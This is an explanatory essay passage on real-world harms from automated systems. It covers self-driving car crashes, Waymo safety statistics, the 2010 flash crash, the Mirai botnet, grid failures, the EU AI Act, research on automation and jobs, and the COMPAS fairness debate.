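At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

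| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path into the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
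| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Declared an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was still about 107 metres away. The path of someone walking steadily across a road is easy to predict from their last few positions, but the software discarded those positions whenever it changed her classification. Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

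The software recognised the emergency when the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which the stopping distance is

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The car could not stop in time within that limit, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. But braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

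The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. With the braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed perfect sensors, but even a much worse result would have been better than the actual crash, in which the car hit her at 39 mph.

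That left only the operator to brake in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it 23 times in the last three minutes, and the final look lasted from six seconds before impact until one second before. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, so an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

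The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Supervision failed because the car seemed reliable enough to ignore, not because it was too intelligent to supervise, as I. J. Good's successors had feared. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong. Three years before the crash, Dietterich and Horvitz had warned about handing control between people and machines. Uber nevertheless cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

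The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The company changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. But engineers who already know the details of a crash can easily design software that would have avoided it.

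### The robotaxi that pulled over

By 2023 some companies were carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October that year in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

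Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible only if nobody is under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

Cruise then made its position worse by leaving the dragging out of its early accounts to officials. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

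### What the newest safety figures compare

Individual crashes can show how a system fails, but not whether it fails more often than people do. Most of the evidence on failure rates concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Waymo also publishes its own analysis, based on crash reports that federal regulators require.

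| | Insurance institute | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison | 222 billion miles over the same years | Police records from the same cities, adjusted for where the robotaxis drive |
| Crashes a driver would normally report to police | 68% fewer | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% fewer |

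The mileage in the institute's column comes from CBT News and the injury figure from Streetsblog (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform people. That assessment is fair, particularly because two organisations with different interests got such similar results for injuries.

The results for single cities are much less certain. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco it found 35% fewer, while Waymo claims 90% fewer. The two San Francisco figures cover different years, and Waymo counts crashes with injuries while the institute also includes those that only dent a bumper. The institute's researchers also had to judge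 which of the robotaxis' many minor bumps a human driver would have reported.

Waymo (2026) announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This number is the difference between the crashes that happened and an estimate of those that human drivers would have had, so nobody can identify the people. The estimate includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal calculation, people never report to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 74%. Some allowance is reasonable, but the right size for any given city is uncertain.

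The figures for serious injuries imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference too large to be luck. Deaths are harder to compare because Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause only about three over Waymo's whole distance. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how a robotaxi compares with a sober taxi driver in a new car. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that it has already mapped. These figures are weak evidence of how safe other companies' cars are.

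Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, as drones with shared software could. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times since the start of the school year. Shared software also lets the company correct every car at once, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update theirs. An earlier update had not ended the violations.

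### How automated systems fail together

Automated systems can also fail together when they react to one another, even if each works as intended. A clear example occurred in US financial markets on 6 May 2010.

Prices had been falling all day because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

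The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They did not want to hold the contracts for long, so they resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume even though few new investors wanted to buy, and the program sold faster as volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was 900. If traders then passed the same contracts around until volume reached 50,000, the target rose to 4,500.

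WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the selling program finished in about 20 minutes. The firm that ran it had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

Major share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points. Many trading firms' computers stopped buying when prices moved so strangely. That protected each firm but left even fewer buyers, and some shares sold for a penny. *The Flash Crash*, a paper on high-frequency trading,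 quotes regulators, who counted more than 20,000 trades across over 300 securities at prices far from normal. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

An equally simple rule stopped the fall in the E-mini. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave people and programs time to place new orders. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the E-mini stopped dropping at that moment, while the share market had no such pause and kept falling. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account.

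The cause is still disputed. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Neither the large sale nor the fake orders would normally have caused so much damage, which suggests that the connections between trading programs mattered at least as much.

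Regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, and these became another automated system to which the others reacted. On 24 August 2015 the pauses went off nearly 1,300 times, and traders had trouble pricing funds because so many of the shares in them were paused.

### An army of cameras

The trading programs did harm by accident, but in 2016 three young Americans used equally simple software to do harm deliberately. Their program, Mirai, searched the internet for cameras, home routers and similar devices, and tried a short list of default passwords that owners had never changed. Its makers could then make all the devices it had broken into send traffic to the same target until it was overloaded.

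*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) measured a peak of 600,000 infected devices. In September 2016, Mirai hit a security blogger and a French hosting company with nearly a terabit of data per second, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In October, another attack disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people on the US East Coast could not reach services such as Twitter and Netflix.

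Mirai could not plan or learn, unlike the AI agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that beginners' techniques could threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet if applied to enough cheap devices. Owners of infected cameras usually noticed nothing and had no reason to fix them. Britain therefore made sellers responsible for security, and since April 2024 it has banned connected consumer products with a shared default password.

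### A neighbourhood built around sensors

In Toronto, people worried about sensors even if they worked as intended. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, another Alphabet company, to plan a 12-acre district called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs proposed timber buildings, heated pavements and underground delivery robots. Sensors would count pedestrians, time the traffic lights and change how kerb space was used during the day.

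People can't avoid being counted on their own street as easily as they can refuse to use an app. Sidewalk Labs promised to remove identifying details from the data. Its privacy adviser Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned in October 2018 when she learned that other companies in the district might not have to do the same. Sidewalk Labs also proposed an independent trust to decide who could use the data. Critics said a private company was writing rules that an elected government should write.

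They were also worried about how much of the city the company would control. Its 2019 master plan covered 190 acres, far more than Quayside, and proposed new public bodies and a share of future revenue for the company. Waterfront Toronto made it return to the original 12 acres and drop the data trust. In May 2020 Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Opponents claimed victory. They had certainly made the project smaller and less profitable, but the pandemic was also a real reason to stop building offices and flats.

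The district was never built, so the surveillance remained a forecast. The dispute over control was about written proposals, which residents could judge before the sensors existed. This is a good example of acting early enough to avoid the Collingridge dilemma, though the city also lost any benefits the project might have brought.

### Blackouts without a villain

People had mostly feared that an attacker, or eventually an AI, would shut down the power grid. In December 2015, human attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In December 2025, other attackers broke into the control equipment of about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Investigators found that some of the equipment still had default passwords, a weakness the Mirai botnet had exploited nine years earlier.

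A far larger failure, with no attacker involved, occurred on 28 April 2025, when most of Spain and Portugal lost power after voltage on the grid rose too high. Automatic protection disconnected generators to save them from damage, which pushed the voltage up further and led other generators to disconnect. The grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large disconnection. As in the flash crash, automatic systems acting to protect their individual owners made the failure worse for everyone.

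The growth of AI has added a similar risk on the demand side. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids, described one incident in a review published in January 2025. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power almost at once. Operators usually plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but this incident left them with too much electricity. The grid stayed up, but data centres are getting larger, which could make similar incidents more serious.

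San Francisco had a smaller chain of failures on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The company had not planned for hundreds of junctions going dark at once, so the staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars stood still in traffic.

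No AI system was running the grid in any of these incidents, so they are poor evidence about how AI would perform in that role. Grid companies use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and wind and solar output, while people and conventional software operate the switches. The incidents do suggest what to test before giving AI more control, such as how hundreds of copies of a system behave when they all receive the same unusual signal.

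### What European law covers

High-risk uses of AI under the European Union's AI Act include systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that protects people or property, or endangers them if it fails. A program that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main would probably qualify, but one that only forecasts next week's water sales probably would not. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate rules for approving vehicles.

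Under the Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, test accuracy and security, and allow for human oversight. For infrastructure systems, suppliers can generally check their own compliance. The oversight requirement looks weak after the Tempe crash, which happened with a person in the driver's seat. The Act requires suppliers to make overseers aware that people tend to trust automation too much, but a warning alone is unlikely to keep someone attentive who, like the Tempe operator, has already made 73 trips.

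These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a law postponing them came into force, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Companies have more time to prepare, but until those dates they can install such systems without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

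The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It probably wouldn't cover the program that sold 75,000 contracts, Mirai, or the devices that disconnected Spain's generators. Other European laws deal with some of these, for example by requiring trading firms to be able to cancel all their algorithms' outstanding orders at once.

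## Jobs and automation

A robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers also does work that people used to be paid for. Norbert Wiener faced automation's effect on jobs in 1949, when a large American company asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices. He refused to advise it, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, to explain why.

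### Wiener's offer to a union

In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he described the machine he would have recommended. A small, cheap computer would take readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells and use them to move shafts. Sensors would report the shafts' positions back to the computer so it could correct itself. Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made companies replace conscripted workers quickly.

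Wiener knew that his refusal would achieve little, because other people would soon have the same idea. So he offered to help the union and suggested that it take part in making the machines and keep the profits for workers. If Reuther preferred to suppress the idea altogether, Wiener would support that too.

His economic argument was that anyone who competes with slaves, human or mechanical, has to accept the conditions of slaves. This is convincing when a machine can do a worker's whole job more cheaply, but much less so when it can do only part of the job, because the worker may then get more done and become worth more to the employer.

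Wiener and Reuther corresponded until 1952, but no joint plan came of it. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Overall unemployment did not rise to match.

### The argument of 1964

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum signed by the chemist Linus Pauling and 34 others. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

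The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that most people can buy things only because they have a wage. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker buys less, companies sell less, and other workers lose their jobs. A country could therefore have machines able to supply everybody and still have millions of poor people. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it worked, rather than slow down automation.

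As evidence, the committee pointed out that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or higher. It also calculated that private industry, on its own, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962. It expected private employers to create hardly any more in the coming years.

But the same figures would appear if the economy were growing too slowly to employ everyone. A commission that Congress created that August concluded that slow growth was the explanation. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

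The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the view that a "glut of productivity" was about to make paid work obsolete. Its reasoning was mostly arithmetic. Unemployment stays level when

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − fall in hours worked.

The published volume's figures for the mid-1960s were roughly 2.8%, 1.9% and 0.4% a year, so output had to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

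Events seemed to prove the commission right almost at once. Unemployment fell from about 5.0% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission to 3.8% when its report came out (Conversable Economist, 2014). Tax cuts and the Vietnam War had increased spending in the meantime, but extra spending should not have lowered unemployment much if machines had really made the workers unnecessary.

The arithmetic doesn't identify which workers lose their jobs, though. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote an introduction to the volume that was not part of the official report. In it, he noted that employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% in seven years, and that farm machinery had pushed many Black workers into cities just as factory jobs there were getting scarcer. Commentary's *Automation and the State* objected that total output had grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs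 for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Reuther and several other members complained that the report lacked urgency.

The commission recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people nobody else would hire. The income proposal was close to the one in the memorandum, although the two groups disagreed about what was wrong with the economy.

### From less toil to lower wages

Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people should welcome this because most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He gave one economic and one psychological reason why they feared it.

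When automation takes over people's work, they usually lose their wages too. Money can replace lost wages more easily than it can fix the psychological effects of unemployment. In their 2015 research agenda, Russell and colleagues cited studies linking unemployment to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, and asked which policies could break those links. Nilsson became more worried over some three decades, and wrote in *The Future of Work* that employment was his main concern about AI. The headline included the words "This Time Is Different".

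The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee brought the subject back to a wide audience with *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argued that digital technology was advancing faster than many workers and companies could adapt, and that a country could get richer while its typical worker did not. *Rise of Concerns About AI* drew on the second book in suggesting that automation was partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage. Foreign competition and weaker unions also held wages down in the same decades.

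In the first book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee also pointed out that computers were starting to do tasks that a programmer can't write down as explicit rules, such as driving a car. This claim soon became central to forecasting. Economists had generally assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, which can be written down as rules.

### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

If automation was no longer limited to routine work, forecasters needed another way to decide which jobs were safe. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, looked for what machines still could not do.

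They started with a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. Merging similar entries and dropping those with missing data left 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

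To rate the rest, they picked nine scores from the database that corresponded to three bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | Scores |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

On the scale for manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

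A program called a classifier then learned how the nine scores were related to the 70 labels. It gave each of the 702 occupations a number f, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those labelled 1, and converted it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. In 2010, these occupations employed about 65 million of the 138 million workers covered, or 47% of US employment. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% were at low risk.

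Most workers in transport, office support and factory production were in the high-risk group. Paralegals were in it too, but lawyers were not. The risk was generally higher in jobs where pay and education were lower.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the hand-labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranked the first as riskier about 89% of the time. But this only shows that it could reproduce the researchers' opinions. If the researchers had all been wrong about what would be hard to automate, the classifier would have reproduced the mistake and still scored well. The 70 hand-labelled occupations were also the ones the researchers found easiest to judge, so the classifier was probably less reliable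 on the other 632.

### Why another team arrived at 9%

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different things, and that many supposedly high-risk jobs include tasks that are hard to automate. When they accounted for the tasks individual workers did, they found that only 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable on average, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

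A simplified example shows how the same work can produce such different figures. An occupation has 100 clerks. Forty mostly enter data, and a machine could do 90% of their work. The other 60 also deal with angry customers, and a machine could do 65% of theirs. A job counts as automatable if a machine could do more than 70% of the work.

| Clerks | Share a machine could do | Counted when rating the occupation | Counted when rating each worker |
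|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who mostly enter data | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| 60 who also handle complaints | 65% | 60 | 0 |
| All 100 | 75% on average | 100 | 40 |

Rating individual workers does not always lower the number counted as high-risk. If a machine could do only 40% of the work of the clerks who handle complaints, the average for the occupation would be 60%. Rating the whole occupation would then count nobody as high-risk, while rating each worker would still count the 40 data clerks. The estimate fell in practice because many people in the high-risk occupations, like the clerks who handle complaints, did work that was harder to automate.

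A later OECD study of 32 countries, summarised in the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), estimated that 14% of jobs had at least a 70% risk of automation and described a further 32% as "quite" vulnerable. The share of jobs counted as at risk therefore depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

Arntz and colleagues were right that jobs with the same title vary a lot, but a low count of automatable jobs can also mislead, because an employer can reorganise the work. In the example, machines could do 75% of the clerks' work in total. The employer could give all the complaints to 25 clerks and dismiss the other 75, although only 40 of the original jobs counted as automatable. Alternatively, cheaper service might attract four times as many customers, and the employer would still need 100 clerks.

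### What neither number measured

Frey and Osborne gave no date for the 47% beyond "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they made "no attempt" to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Journalists often left that out. By 2025 the United States had over 20 million more payroll jobs than in 2013, which does not contradict their paper because they had not forecast mass unemployment.

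Neither team compared the cost of a machine with the wages it would save. If wages are low enough, employers may keep people in a job for decades after a machine could do it. Frey and Osborne mention that mechanised cotton production began in eighteenth-century Britain partly because wages there were high relative to the price of machines. Laws and public resistance can also delay automation, as robotaxi companies have found.

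Both estimates also left out new kinds of work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so the omission is understandable, but an estimate without new work can only measure possible losses. Even so, new jobs may not appear soon enough or near enough to help the people who lost the old ones.

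### What industrial robots did

Economists can avoid some of these problems by studying machines that companies have already installed. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. Areas that had long depended on industries such as car making received many more robots than other areas did.

A simple comparison could mislead, because a factory already in trouble might buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict how many each American area would get. Trouble at a particular American factory would not affect that prediction.

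Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This came to about 400,000 jobs in total, a serious loss for the places concerned but only about 0.3% of US employment. Comparing areas is also better at finding local damage than benefits that spread across the country, such as cheaper cars, so they had to rely on an economic model to allow for those benefits.

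The result was different in Germany, which had far more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2017) found that robots reduced manufacturing employment there but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Manufacturers rarely dismissed workers because of robots, and instead hired fewer young people.

### Language models and exposure

Language models changed which jobs looked vulnerable. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, rated the tasks in a later version of the database Frey and Osborne had used. They called a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

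Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, nearly the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had found. They had expected creative and social skills to protect people's jobs for a decade or two, and noted that no chatbot had yet convinced the judges of an annual Turing test that it was human. Ten years later, programs could write passable advertisements and legal letters, but robots still could not clean an ordinary house.

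A job can be exposed to AI without being at risk. Suppose five of a paralegal's ten equally long tasks are exposed, and AI halves the time each of those five takes. She would save a quarter of her time. She might use it to handle more cases, go home earlier or do work that a colleague used to do. Only the last of these puts anyone's job in danger. The ratings are also out of date, since they describe the models of early 2023, before AI agents could work through a long task by themselves.

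### From adoption to output

A job's exposure to AI affects a company's staff only once the company adopts AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures. This is fast for a business technology, but a firm that uses AI only to write job advertisements counts the same as one that has reorganized all its office work around it.

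Adoption may raise output less than people expect. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is one step in making a program. If testing and deciding what to build take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more code waiting to be tested.

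In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official records of pay and hours to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects of more than 1%. Their data ended in 2024, so they provide little evidence about the much more capable systems that came afterwards.

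### Young workers since ChatGPT

The strongest sign of job losses so far is among people at the start of their careers. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. A year later, in an update with a title beginning "No Widespread Displacement", they put the gap for young workers at 19%.

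The 19% gap is relative to employment among young people in other jobs. If that employment had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to about 89, or 11%. If it had not grown at all, the exposed group's fall would be the full 19%. Some of the young people who were not hired as programmers will have found other work, so the gap cannot be added to the unemployment figures.

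A rival explanation is remote work. The jobs most exposed to language models are done at a computer, and many of them moved to people's homes during the pandemic. Beginners learn a lot from sitting next to experienced colleagues, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less teaching. This would produce a gap between young and old workers in much the same occupations, even if AI had no effect.

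The Stanford economists tested this explanation by leaving out occupations that people can do from home, and the gap remained. That weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because few highly exposed jobs are left, and those may not be typical of the rest. The economists also compared workers within the same company so that a bad year for the whole company would not distort the result, but a change that affected only its programmers still could. For instance, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many programmers in the pandemic began to cut back before ChatGPT came out.

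High unemployment among recent graduates is also hard to attribute to AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York initially put their unemployment rate at 5.8% for early 2025, well above the rate for all workers. But recent graduates were already doing worse than the average worker in 2022, when hardly any employer was using a language model, so AI may have made their position worse but cannot have started the trend.

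A more direct test compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University did this in 2025 with employment histories from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. After early 2023, the number of junior staff at adopters fell relative to other firms, while the number of senior staff hardly changed. Most of the difference came from slower hiring, as it had with robots in Germany.

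This is better evidence than exposure alone, because it links the loss to firms that were using the technology. It isn't conclusive, since firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from their rivals in other ways, including how heavily they hired in 2021. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has yet cleanly separated the size of that effect from the effects of other causes.

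A fall in hiring is also easier to overlook than a factory closure, because nobody is dismissed. It may take years to hurt employers. A law firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and can hire experienced lawyers from other firms, but only while those firms keep training them.

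## Whether distant and immediate harms compete for attention

Drones, robotaxis and changes in hiring affect people now, and researchers can study them without a theory of superintelligence. Some of these researchers think that talk of superintelligence makes their work harder because it draws money and attention away from people harmed by existing software. Criticism of software in use is about as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion and began with a very simple program.

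### From a talking program to missile warnings

In 1966, a year after Good's paper, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords in what a person typed and used them to form a question or a request to say more. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists hoped such programs would one day treat patients.

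These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if a computer could make them. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He also thought computers helped people avoid responsibility. The Pentagon had used its computers to falsify reports of secret bombing in Cambodia, and an admiral then complained that "we had to become slaves to these damned computers".

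John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum did leave it unclear which tasks require wisdom. But his point about responsibility applies however intelligent the machine is, so progress in AI has not made it obsolete.

In 1981, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, began discussing whether a computer error could start a nuclear war. Their discussion grew into an organization called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. One member, Brian Cantwell Smith, wrote about an alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning radar detected the rising moon and the system reported a Soviet missile attack. Smith argued that a program can meet its specification and still fail. The robot vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook is another example of this problem.

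The group opposed President Reagan's plan for computer-controlled missile defence. Later it campaigned against a company that wanted to sell discs containing personal details of about 120 million Americans. Its members evidently saw no conflict in working on both a threat to civilisation and the everyday problem of junk mail.

### Two kinds of fairness in court

COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to American courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, journalists compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

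| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied, in effect, that the last row was the important one. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups.

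Both sides had a reasonable idea of fairness, but the two ideas conflict. Suppose 54 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 42 of 100 in another. Suppose also that a score is equally reliable for both, so that in each group 70% of the people it rates high-risk reoffend, as do 30% of those it rates low-risk. To match these rates, the score must rate 60 people high-risk in the first group and 30 in the second. It therefore wrongly rates as high-risk 18 of the 46 people in the first group who don't reoffend (39%), compared with 9 of 58 in the second (16%).

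*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that every risk score faces this conflict unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

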